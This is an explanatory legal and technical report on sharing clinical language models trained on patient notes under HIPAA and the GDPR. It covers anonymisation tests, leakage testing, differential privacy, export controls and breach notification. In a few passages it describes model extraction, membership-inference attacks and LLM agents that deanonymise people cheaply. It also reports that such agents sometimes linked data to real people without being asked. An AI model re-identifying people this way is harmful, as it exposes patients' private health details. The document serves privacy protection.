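According to HHS, experts also consider how stable a feature is, how easily a recipient could find it elsewhere with a name attached, and how far it distinguishes one patient from others. A birth date never changes and appears in public records, whereas a blood glucose reading varies and is rarely available outside the clinic. The price of public records can also matter. When HHS wrote its guidance, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient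 data could be riskier in North Carolina.

These methods were designed for tables, and a model has no rows to count. An expert could instead use the success rate of a simulated attack, but would have to choose the attack, what the attacker knows, and whether to report the rate for the average patient or the most exposed one. HHS says experts try to find the record most vulnerable to identification. This favours reporting the risk to the most exposed patient, which Knolle and colleagues showed an average can hide.

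### *EDPS v SRB*

In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU made the European test depend more on who holds the data. The case (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025) arose from the 2017 failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

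The SRB had not told commenters that Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that this broke the duty to inform them. A lower EU court annulled the finding in 2023, and the Court of Justice set that judgment aside.

The Court made three points that matter for model files. First, Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. Second, pseudonymised data is not automatically personal "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*), because its status depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify someone. Third, a controller's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on what the controller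 knows when it collects the data, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes that regulation as very closely modelled on the GDPR.

Suppose the hospital sends version A's file to a research institute, and the model can reproduce stripped notes. The hospital can match those notes to its patients, but the institute may have no realistic way to do so. The file could then be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute. In that case, the institute would have no GDPR duties for the file. The hospital would still need legal grounds to send it and would have to tell patients about the recipient. The ruling would help little with version B, because anyone can read a name the model prints.

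A discharge note records the doctor's opinions, so it contains personal data about the doctor as well as the patient. According to HHS, Safe Harbor doesn't require the hospital to remove its doctors' names. Version A could therefore repeat a named doctor's opinion without breaching HIPAA, but the GDPR would apply to that passage.

The EDPB reads the judgment to mean that data becomes personal if its holder is reasonably likely to pass it to a third party who may be able to identify someone. The data is then personal for the transfer and for what the third party does next, and indirectly for the original holder. If the institute intends to post version A online, it can't rely on its own inability to identify the patients.

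### The draft anonymisation guidelines

The EDPB adopted its draft Guidelines 02/2026 on 7 July 2026 to update the 2014 guidance. The draft contains three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can link a record to other information about the same person in a way that could identify them.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

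Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to investigate further, because the failure doesn't always mean that someone can identify a person.

The criteria on isolation and linkage suit tables of records better than model weights. The inference criterion matters most for a model file, and the EDPB explicitly applies it to AI models. A person might prompt a model with what they already know about a patient to learn something new. The law firm Freshfields also reads this criterion as covering generative models that leak individual training data in response to queries.

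An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and must rely on the data under assessment. An inference that could be drawn from general knowledge or data about the whole population isn't meaningful, even if it is correct.

The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference relies on a particular patient's notes by comparing results obtained with and without those notes in the original data. Knolle and colleagues did much the same. A hospital could copy their method for a small classifier, but it could hardly retrain a 9-billion-parameter language model for each of its 200,000 notes. Comparing patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, as Ronaghi and colleagues did, approximates this test with less computation.

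The EDPB's draft also covers how accurate an attack must be. The result must be close enough, and the attacker confident enough "in the circumstances at hand", to distinguish people and treat them differently, but certainty isn't required. An attack that works on only one person can still count. But if someone tries to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, gets one right, and can't tell which one, the EDPB says the attack is not effective enough to violate the criterion.

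As in Opinion 28/2024, a model file falls under the GDPR if even one patient is identifiable, because a hospital can't divide the model's parameters by patient.

The EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people sometimes identify others by accident. This weakens Ghassemi's argument that someone who already has much of a patient's record has little reason to attack the model. A hospital may still consider what the attacker would gain, but only to judge whether that would justify the cost and effort.

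### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have put a holder-based definition of personal data into Article 4(1) of the GDPR. Information would not have been personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person, even if someone else, including a later recipient, could. The institute in the example could then have treated version A as anonymous even if it expected to pass the file to someone who could recognise a patient.

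The EDPB and the EDPS issued a joint opinion objecting to the change. White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Member states had opposed it since February 2026, and the position they agreed in October keeps the existing definition.

The European Parliament had not settled its position when the member states agreed theirs. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal's data protection and online privacy provisions. On 19 November, a coalition was still urging EU legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights, according to *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement published by the French human rights group LDH. The GDPR's current definition therefore still applies.

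Even the Commission's version would have done little to help the hospital that trained the model, because the hospital has the original notes and can identify the patients whichever definition applies.

### Recipients of an open download

HIPAA's rule does not define "anticipated recipient". A hospital that posts a model for cardiology researchers, but lets anyone download it, could argue only weakly that it anticipates no other recipients, because it knows that relatives, employers and data brokers can also obtain the file. An expert who ignores them is assessing a more restricted release than the one the hospital has chosen.

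EU law is clearer on this question for published information. In *OC v Commission*, the Court of Justice had to decide whether readers of a press release could identify the person it described. The press release was intended for journalists, so the EDPB says the assessment had to consider at least what an investigative journalist could find out, not just what an average reader could. A hospital that posts weights on a model-sharing site should likewise expect that some recipients will know how to run extraction attacks.

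Restricting access can change the result. In another example, the EDPB describes a research institute that has deleted its original patient data but kept a table of each patient's sex, year of birth and approximate postcode. Someone who knew that a patient was in the table could link them to a row. The institute keeps the table under strong security. When it assesses the risk, it considers the staff, hackers, accidental recipients and public authorities who might still obtain the table. It leaves out patients' friends and relatives because they are extremely unlikely to receive a leaked copy. If the institute published the table, it would have to consider them too.

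Recipients' abilities also change over time. HHS notes that some experts certify data only for a limited period, based on how they expect computing power and other data sources to develop. Data already shared does not automatically lose its de-identified status when the period ends, but the hospital needs an expert to reassess any later releases to the same recipient. The EDPB expects organisations to allow for foreseeable technology from the start and recommends a safety margin.

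### Automated re-identification

AI agents can now cheaply identify who wrote some anonymous texts. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) tested an agent that searches the web for the person behind a set of anonymous posts. They started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, summarised what each had written, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the identifications it made were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

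These people were easier to find than most because they had not hidden their identities. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 transcripts of interviews with scientists, which had been partially redacted for privacy. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Those transcripts are more like version A's notes, although scientists discussing their published work leave more traces online than most patients do.

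Lermen and colleagues used language models to test larger searches. The models extracted telling details from one set of profiles, searched for similar profiles in another, compared the best candidates and estimated how confident to be in each match. The researchers projected that with a million candidates, the method would find about 35% of the true matches, with 90% of its answers correct. They call this a coarse extrapolation because their largest test had 10,000 candidates.

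They also report that the method would still find about 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is weak, because 90% precision would allow only about one false match per million people without a true match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Finding no false matches among 5,000 is compatible with a false-match rate of 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of the reported matches would be correct.

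Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed. Lermen and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, and another in which medical records and chatbot conversations still revealed sensitive details after commercial software had removed the identifiers. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents recovered 79.2% of identities from sparse film ratings, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents sometimes linked data to real people without being asked, so a recipient could identify a patient without intending to.

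Legally, these results mainly weaken the argument that identification would take disproportionate effort. If someone extracted 1,000 stripped notes from version A, searching for the patients would cost $1,000 to $4,000 at the prices Lermen and colleagues report, which an insurer or data broker could easily afford. The tests date from early 2026, and newer agents are probably better.

The effect depends on what a note contains. HHS lists three conditions for linking a record to a person: the record must be distinctive, another source must contain the person's name, and there must be a way to connect the two. An agent can connect a record to names on the web. A note about a trapeze artist and a twin with the same tumour meets all three conditions if a newspaper has written about them. A note with only blood pressures and potassium levels may be just as distinctive, but an agent can't find matching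 readings online unless someone has published or leaked them.

Under Expert Determination, the expert therefore has good reason to run such an agent on anything the model reproduces, a step that Safe Harbor does not require.

### One membership test, two degrees of certainty

An attacker's prior suspicions can matter as much as the attack itself. Suppose a clinic releases a model trained on the records of 1,000 cancer patients, and an attacker has a membership test that correctly flags 5% of the patients in the training data and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

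An insurer runs the test on records from 1,000,000 people, including all 1,000 patients. It flags 50 of the patients and 999 other people. Only 50 of the 1,049 hits, about 5%, are correct.

An employer has the same test and one employee's blood results. The employee has often been away on the clinic's treatment days, so the employer already thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee was in the training data. If the test flags the employee, that probability rises to about 98%.

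The rule behind both results is

odds after a hit = odds before × (5% / 0.1%) = odds before × 50

| Probability before the test | Probability after a hit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 15% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |

When the employer uses the test, it still misses 95% of the patients in the training data. If it doesn't flag the employee, the employer's estimate falls only from 50% to 49%.

Under the GDPR, the insurer's search resembles the EDPB's salary example, because the insurer can't tell which 50 of the 1,049 hits are right. The search alone probably doesn't identify anyone. But the hospital can't rely entirely on that conclusion, because each person flagged is about 48 times as likely as the average candidate to be one of the cancer patients, and an insurer might charge everyone flagged more. It could also use the hits as a shortlist and have an agent look for further evidence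 about each person. The EDPB counts such a combination of steps as a means of identification if someone is reasonably likely to use it.

The employer's result would probably fail the inference criterion. It concerns a known person, that person could lose a job over it, and it relies on the patient's own record, because the test flags patients in the training data 50 times as often as other people. If each of the 1,000 patients had one acquaintance with similar suspicions and a suitable record, the test would expose about 50 of them, and the clinic can't rule out such acquaintances when anyone can download the model. This weakens any argument by the clinic that a 5% chance of flagging any given patient is insignificant.

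Under HIPAA, the first question is whether a hit identifies anyone, since both attackers already know whose record they are testing. HHS treats a name as PHI when it is listed with an indication that the person "was treated at a certain clinic", which supports counting a reliable hit as a disclosure.

The expert then has to consider who will receive the file. If it goes only to a laboratory that knows nothing about the patients, a starting probability of 0.1% is reasonable, and about 5% of hits would be right. That is below the European Medicines Agency's threshold of 0.09 (9%), although the agency didn't design it for this purpose. If anyone can download the file, the expert has to consider the employer, for whom 98% of hits would be right.

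An expert could also report the chance that the test detects a given patient, which is 5% for both attackers. HHS doesn't prescribe a measure, so one expert could approve an open release because of the 5% while another refused it because of the 98%. If the expert documents both figures and the prior knowledge assumed for each, the hospital can at least see which risk it is accepting.

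## Safeguards and access rules for sharing clinical models

A hospital can lower the risk of releasing a model by removing identifying details from the notes before training and by limiting how much any one note can affect the model during training. Afterwards, it can test the model and restrict who uses it. Some of these steps can take the model file outside HIPAA or the GDPR, while others only make sharing it easier to justify under those laws.

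### Cleaning the training notes

Swedish researchers have built close counterparts of versions A and B. In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) compared two BERT models based on the same patient records from Karolinska University Hospital, about 2.8 billion words. One was trained on the unaltered text. The other was trained after software had replaced names, places, dates and telephone numbers with realistic substitutes, for example by swapping one Swedish surname for another or moving a date by a week or two.

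The researchers then tuned both models for five tasks, using either real notes or notes cleaned by one of two programs. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Task | Real text throughout | Cleaned text throughout, weaker program | Cleaned text throughout, stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking drugs, diagnoses, findings and body parts | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.853 |
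| Assigning a group of diagnosis codes | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Marking diagnoses and how certain they are | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Rating the certainty of diagnoses in a whole note | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.733 |
| Recognising harm caused by drugs | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.205 |

Of 150 comparisons between models, 126 showed no statistically significant difference. In 11 of the others, real text gave better results than cleaned text at the tuning stage. However, chance alone would likely produce seven or eight significant differences across the 150 comparisons. No model trained entirely on cleaned text did significantly worse than one trained on real text.

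The researchers tested the cleaned models on cleaned notes, which are easier for them than the real notes they would face on a ward. Vakili and colleagues cite an older study in which a model trained on cleaned notes had to work on unaltered ones, and its score fell from 0.862 to 0.728. That model's task was to find identifiers, which depends on real names more than most tasks do, but the hospital should still try version A on real notes before relying on it. Another limit of the tests is that BERT doesn't write notes, though it is hard to see why a model that does would need patients' real telephone numbers.

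In its own tests, the stronger program found every first name and 98% of surnames, but only 90% of full dates and 81% of telephone numbers. If each of the hospital's 200,000 notes contained one surname, about 4,000 real surnames would remain.

De-identification software misses some names in clinical notes, and these misses are less harmful if the software replaces the names it finds with realistic substitutes. If it leaves blanks instead, any surname that a model reproduces from the cleaned notes will be real. With substitutes, a reader can't tell the few real surnames from the many invented ones. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method doesn't take this into account, but an expert could under Expert Determination.

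Under the GDPR, removing identifying details from the training data helps the finished model pass the EDPB's anonymity test, but a program that looks for names and dates will leave in other details that could identify a patient, such as being a trapeze artist or having a twin.

Vakili and colleagues could not measure how much less the cleaned model leaked. They cite work showing that membership inference, a common way to estimate memorisation, performs poorly on models trained on pseudonymised text. The estimated number of missed identifiers still gives an upper limit on how many the model could have memorised.

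### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one record, whether or not the record contains a name. The usual method caps how far a single record can shift the parameters at each training step, then adds random noise. In its standard form, the guarantee is

P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

where M is the training procedure, D is the full dataset, D′ is the same dataset without one record, and R is any set of possible results. If δ is zero, no model file can be more than e^ε times as likely to result from training with a patient's record as from training without it. By Bayes' rule, this limits what an attacker can learn from the file:

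odds of membership afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds of membership before

Suppose an attacker initially estimates a 1% chance that a patient was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, those odds can rise by a factor of at most about 2.7, which limits the attacker's new estimate to about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000 and the limit is about 97%.

| ε | Largest factor | Limit starting from 1% | Limit starting from 50% |
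|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

The insurer and the employer considered earlier used a membership test that flagged 5% of patients in the training data and 0.1% of other people. If the model had been trained with ε = 1, any test with the same rate of false alarms could flag at most 0.27% of the patients.

The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever the attacker knows, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. For this reason, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues consider it well suited to model weights, which a hospital can't withdraw after release (*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, 2026). The limit describes the worst case, so ε = 8 doesn't rule out an attacker becoming 97% sure, but a real attacker may be less certain.

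A hospital also needs a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of patients. A procedure that published each patient's entire note with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. If δ were 1 in 100,000, that procedure would publish two of the hospital's 200,000 notes on average.

A patient's protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers one note or everything about one patient. If it covers single notes with ε = 1, a patient with eight notes has a guarantee of only ε = 8. Even a guarantee for all of a patient's own notes doesn't cover facts about that patient in a relative's note, such as the twin's.

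The noise added for differential privacy makes models less accurate. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays. Differential privacy with ε = 7.89 reduced the average AUC for diagnosis from 0.90 to 0.87. That loss is modest, but the privacy guarantee is weak, since an attacker who was 1% sure that a patient's record was in the training data could in principle become 96% sure. Performance also appeared to fall more for difficult diagnoses. For stronger privacy settings, Domingo-Ferrer estimated a much larger loss of ten percentage points or more.

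Brännvall and colleagues note that developers of large models often choose a loose limit on leakage because a strict one makes the predictions too imprecise. Actual leakage may be far below that limit, but developers need leakage tests to show this.

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets a maximum ε. The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines don't mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each patient, with a tiny δ, would give either an expert under HIPAA or a European authority strong evidence. A guarantee of ε = 8 would prove little without good test results.

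### Leakage tests before release

The best time to test a model is before release, while the hospital still has the notes and knows which patients' notes were used. If an attack fails, either the model is well protected or the attack was too weak. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods as laboratories validate measuring instruments, so that each result comes with a known detection limit.

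Suppose the hospital picks 1,000 patients at random, tries to extract their notes from version A and fails every time. Even if the attack never misses a leak, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with the exposure of 3 in 1,000 patients, or 600 of the 200,000. The hospital could test every patient, but a weak attack could still miss all the leaks.

The hospital could check how weak its simulated attack is by adding notes about invented patients to the training data and seeing whether the test detects them. If the test misses invented notes that the model can complete word for word, it may be missing real ones too. The invented patients should include unusual cases, since a test on typical notes is weak evidence of the risk to a patient like the trapeze artist.

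If the hospital can't take a file back, it should assume an attacker who knows more than any likely recipient. That assumption leaves a margin for better-informed attackers, but not necessarily for better attack methods. Most established membership tests also use only a model's outputs, so they might miss what its parameters reveal. Brännvall and colleagues cite work in which researchers reconstructed a significant part of a classifier's training data from its parameters.

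If a test finds a few exposed patients, leaving them out and training again can expose others. In an experiment that Brännvall and colleagues describe, researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Records that had been safe became exposed, perhaps because they were now the unusual ones. So the hospital would have to test the new model from the beginning.

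Good test results support a claim of anonymity under the GDPR and an expert's finding under HIPAA, but they are not sufficient under either law. Bad results can cause the hospital to lose its Safe Harbor status.

### Checks in secure research environments

Staff in secure research environments have to decide whether other people's models can leave. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), produced by the GRAIMATTER project, gives a detailed British procedure for this. The project's members found no data breach from a trained model in their literature search, but they wanted controls in place before one happened.

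Under the procedure, staff and researchers first agree on which facts in the data are sensitive. Staff also set aside some patients' data that the researchers never see. When the researchers ask to export a model, staff:

- check that the file is of an accepted type, and read the training code for signs that someone has hidden data in the model
- run the model on the data they set aside, to confirm that it does what the researchers say
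- compare the size of the file with the size of the training data
- simulate membership and attribute inference, comparing patients in the training data with those set aside, and look beyond the average result

The size check works well for a small risk calculator, because a file much smaller than the dataset can't contain all of it. Version B would fail the check. If it has 9 billion parameters of two bytes each, its file is 18 gigabytes, about nine times the size of the notes. Version A would also fail, as would almost any large language model that a hospital tunes on its own records.

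DARE UK warns that support vector machines and Gaussian processes, like nearest-neighbour models, store training records. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups of patients and keeps the records that define it, while a Gaussian process keeps earlier patients' records so it can compare new patients with them. The legal argument over whether weights are patient data hardly arises for these models, because anyone who opens the file can read the records.

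DARE UK considers such models generally unsuitable for release unless researchers train them with differential privacy or on aggregated data. It recommends the same precautions for deep networks with enough parameters to memorise records. Researchers can redesign some of the older models. For instance, a nearest-neighbour model can count the past patients within a fixed distance and add noise to the count, but this makes it less accurate.

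*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that some of the same researchers built to carry out the checks. It works in two stages. The first, before training, warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into ever smaller groups, and the default setting in a popular software library lets a group contain a single patient. The environment's staff can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers can't edit.

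SACRO-ML runs attacks on the trained model. One attack tests whether a patient's record was in the training data. To estimate the worst case, it gives the attacker far more help than a real one would have, including the true list of who was in that data. Another attack hides one fact in each record and measures how often it can be recovered from the model. The test then divides the success rate for patients in the training data by the rate for other patients. A ratio above 1 points to leakage rather than ordinary prediction.

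These tests suit models that predict a category or a risk. None of the attacks that Smith and colleagues describe involves prompting a model to write text, so they wouldn't show whether version B reproduces patients' notes. Before exporting version B, an environment would also need to run tests like those of Ronaghi and colleagues.

Finland relies more on documentation. Before a model can leave a secure environment, the country's health data authority, Findata, has applicants complete a questionnaire about how they built the model and how people will use it. Attack testing is one of many questions, according to Brännvall and colleagues. The questionnaire takes little work and may be enough for a formula with a handful of coefficients based on thousands of patients, but it would be weak evidence that a language model is safe to release.

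Refusing every export would be safer for patients, but *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other researchers can't reproduce a result if the model behind it has to stay where it was built.

### Contracts and query limits

A contract that limits who receives the model file can change the risk that an expert or a data protection authority has to assess, though the file's contents stay the same. In Europe, the hospital would also need technical measures.

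HIPAA's data use agreements cover limited data sets, which can't include names, so they are of little use for version B. An institutional review board or privacy board could instead waive patient authorisation, which would let the hospital disclose the file to a research partner.

DARE UK recommends a licence that bans attempts to extract personal data and restricts the model to a stated purpose, even when the model is open source. A hospital can enforce such a licence against a known partner, but if anyone can download the model, it may never learn who broke the terms. DARE UK also wants public registers to list each exported model, so that patients can see where their data has been used.

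Limits on queries are technical and so harder to ignore, but people can get around them. A service that returns only a diagnosis, without a probability, still leaks enough for some membership attacks. An attacker can avoid a per-account cap on queries by opening many accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite one AI company's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together made more than 16 million exchanges with its models to copy them. A hospital that offers query access should therefore verify who its users are. Even if it later closes the service, users keep the answers they already have.

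### Three ways of sharing in practice

According to PhysioNet's 2024 guidelines, researchers should share models trained on MIMIC records under the same agreement as the records themselves. Researchers anywhere in the world can obtain such a model, but they must first identify themselves, complete training in research with human data, and sign the agreement, which includes a promise not to identify patients.

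By contrast, anyone can download the weights of Bio_ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on notes from the MIMIC-III collection, from Hugging Face without signing an agreement. Its developers released it in 2019, five years before PhysioNet issued its guidelines. The best evidence on its risk is fairly reassuring, since Lehman and colleagues recovered nothing meaningful with simple attacks on similar models. But if someone finds a better attack, PhysioNet can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

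The Swedish team shares its cleaned model with academics worldwide. Vakili and colleagues say that sharing with companies is difficult because the GDPR's research provisions don't cover commercial use. Under the EDPB's later draft guidelines, however, commercial research can qualify.

NHS England paused its Foresight project even though the model never left its secure environment. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built the model to predict the next events in a patient's medical history. They started from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, according to Ball (2025) in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*. They trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. King's College London says the records ran from November 2018 to the end of 2023, and that the model was restricted to research related to Covid-19. The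 British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre arranged the access, said that both the model and the data would remain under NHS control.

The objection came from family doctors, who are controllers of their patients' records. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that data collected for Covid-19 research was being used to train an AI model. On 4 June 2025, the RCGP (2025) said that the committee wanted the processing paused and NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project that month. In July, the patient privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator that the researchers had run Foresight under an approval meant for work on Covid-19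 and heart disease.

The dispute was about permission to train, so no leakage test could have settled it. There was also disagreement about whether the data was personal. DESIblitz quotes an NHS England spokesperson as saying that the data was anonymised and that the GDPR "would therefore not apply". medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) insists that it was still personal data. NHS England's position looks doubtful, at least for its own use of the data, because it is hard to anonymise detailed histories of almost everyone in a country by removing names and addresses.

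As of July 2026, NHS England still described the project as "currently paused". The researchers published a preprint in August. According to medConfidential, it contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not asked staff to check any results before the pause. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that a new legal direction in 2026 allows wider use of the Covid-19 data. That could remove one obstacle, but there is no sign that the project has resumed.

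medConfidential argues that large models should never leave such environments, and that researchers should export what they have learned instead, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This works when the aim is a finding. It doesn't help a hospital that needs the model itself to draft notes or flag patients at risk, unless the hospital can run it inside the environment. The group also says that Foresight almost certainly has patient data embedded in it. That is plausible, but nobody has published a leakage test.

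### What can leave the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) will give researchers a common way to use health records across the EU. They will request a permit from a national health data access body, then work on the data in a secure processing environment. As adopted, the regulation applies these rules from 26 March 2029 to most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and from 26 March 2031 to some others, such as genetic data.

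Article 53 lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms among the permitted purposes, so researchers will be able to build models there. But Article 73(2) requires the access body to review each download request, including requests for models, and to let users take out only non-personal data. Article 61 also requires users to publish their results, normally within 18 months of finishing, and the results may contain only anonymous data.

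Article 73(2) doesn't mention trained models, but the same condition should apply to them, so users can export a model from the environment if it passes the anonymity test. The access body will have to decide what evidence of anonymity is sufficient. The Commission has until March 2027 to set technical requirements for the environments, and these could include checks on models.

Researchers should run their tests early, because nobody can compare the model with patients' records once the data has been deleted from the environment. The regulation requires this deletion within six months after the permit expires.

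The hospital doesn't need a permit to train on its own patients' notes, so the download rule wouldn't apply to versions A and B. It would apply if an outside researcher built the same models from the same notes through an access body. In that case, version B would almost certainly have to stay inside, and version A could leave only with convincing evidence for every patient.

### The hospital's choices

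Under HIPAA, the choices for version A depend mainly on how well the hospital cleaned the notes, while those for version B depend on what the file contains.

| Route | Version A under HIPAA | Version B under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Lawful if the notes met Safe Harbor, or if an expert approves the file for release to the public | Lawful if an expert approves the file for release to the public; otherwise only with patients' authorisation |
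| Download under agreement | Lawful on the same terms, except that an expert need only consider the likely recipients | Lawful if an expert approves the file for those recipients, or if a board waives authorisation for a research project |
| Query access for outsiders | Lawful on the same terms | Each output that contains PHI is a disclosure and needs its own permission |
| Use by the hospital's own staff | Lawful | Lawful for treatment and health care operations, with safeguards for the PHI |

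Under the GDPR, clean notes are not enough for version A, because the hospital has to show what the model itself could reveal.

| Route | Version A under the GDPR | Version B under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Lawful if the file is anonymous whoever downloads it | In practice, lawful only with patients' explicit consent, unless the hospital can prove that the file is anonymous |
| Download under agreement | The file may be anonymous for the recipient, but the hospital needs legal grounds to send it if it could still identify patients | The hospital and the recipient each need grounds under Articles 6 and 9, which national research law may provide |
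| Query access for outsiders | The hospital needs grounds for any output that identifies a patient | The same, but such outputs are much more likely |
| Use by the hospital's own staff | Lawful with grounds under Articles 6 and 9, if the file contains personal data | The same, but the hospital would struggle to justify leaving in the names |

An American hospital with properly de-identified notes can therefore post version A publicly, while a European hospital would be legally safer giving it to a research institute under contract.

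Under both laws, the hospital's realistic choices for version B are to keep it on the wards or share it with a named research partner. The hospital could instead build a third model for release. It would train this model on notes with substitute names, and use differential privacy if the model remains accurate enough with it. It would also add records of invented patients to the training data to check its leakage tests.

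## What the law requires once a released model is found to leak

Suppose the hospital posted its model for open download a year ago. An outside researcher now emails the hospital a passage produced by the model that matches a patient's discharge note. The hospital has to decide whom to tell, how quickly, and what to do about the model.

### Breach notices under HIPAA

HIPAA's breach rule, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2009), presumes that any disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is a breach. The hospital can avoid notifying anyone only if it shows, through a risk assessment of at least four factors, a "low probability" that the PHI has been compromised.

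If the hospital posted version B and the passage contains a patient's name and diagnosis, the assessment would look roughly like this:

| Factor | What the hospital would find |
|---|---|
| What the PHI is, and how easily someone could identify the patient | The passage names the patient |
| Who received it | The researcher may be trustworthy, but anyone could download the file |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | The researcher read it, and the hospital can't tell who else did |
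| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | The researcher can delete the passage, but the hospital can't recall the file |

The hospital has the burden of proof, so it would almost certainly have to notify this patient. Arguing that nobody can read model weights wouldn't remove that duty. The rule exempts PHI only if the hospital made it unreadable by a method HHS has approved, such as encryption, and training a model isn't an approved method.

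The hospital will find it harder to decide which other patients to notify. It must write to everyone whose PHI it reasonably believes someone accessed, acquired, used or disclosed, so it should try the researcher's method on the rest of the training notes. If it finds other notes that the model can reproduce, it might argue that nobody has extracted them. When HHS adopted the four factors in 2013, it gave the example of a stolen laptop that was recovered and a forensic examination that showed nobody had opened the records. The hospital can't examine the computers of everyone who downloaded its model, so it would struggle to prove that nobody had extracted the notes.

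The hospital must send notices without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The 60 days start no later than the day any member of staff learns of it. If a nurse opens the researcher's email on 1 March and forwards it to the privacy officer in April, the deadline is still 30 April.

The period also starts if the hospital would have known about the breach "by exercising reasonable diligence". A patient's lawyer could argue that a basic leakage test would have exposed version B before release, and that the hospital was therefore already ten months late when the researcher wrote. The rule doesn't mention leakage tests, and a court might reject the argument. But the rule still gives hospitals a reason to test models trained on identified data, whereas Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition discourages testing.

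The hospital must send the notices by post, or by email if the patient has agreed. If it lacks current addresses for ten or more patients, it must post a notice on its home page for 90 days or use major media, and provide a free telephone number. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients. For a smaller breach, it can wait to notify HHS until 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell the local media. With 200,000 patients in the training data, a model that exposes one in 400 would affect 500 people.

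For version A, the hospital may not have to notify anyone after receiving the same email. If the training notes met Safe Harbor, the file contained no PHI when the hospital posted it, even if the passage is about the trapeze artist. The hospital would still have to reconsider leaving the file online, because it might now have actual knowledge that the note identifies someone. Tonekaboni and colleagues say it is legally uncertain how the actual-knowledge requirement applies to leaking models.

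If version A prints a real surname that the cleaning software missed, the notes did not meet Safe Harbor and the presumption of a breach applies. The first factor may help a hospital that used substitute names, unless the researcher has worked out which surname is real, for example by searching online.

Some leaks inside the hospital don't count as breaches. If a doctor accidentally sees another patient's details in an automatic suggestion and deletes them, the rule's exception for good-faith, unintentional access by staff would probably apply, but it wouldn't if the wrong patient took the details home.

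A company that trained or hosts the model as the hospital's business associate must report a breach to the hospital within 60 days and identify the affected patients if it can. If the company is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's own 60-day deadline starts running when the company discovers the breach.

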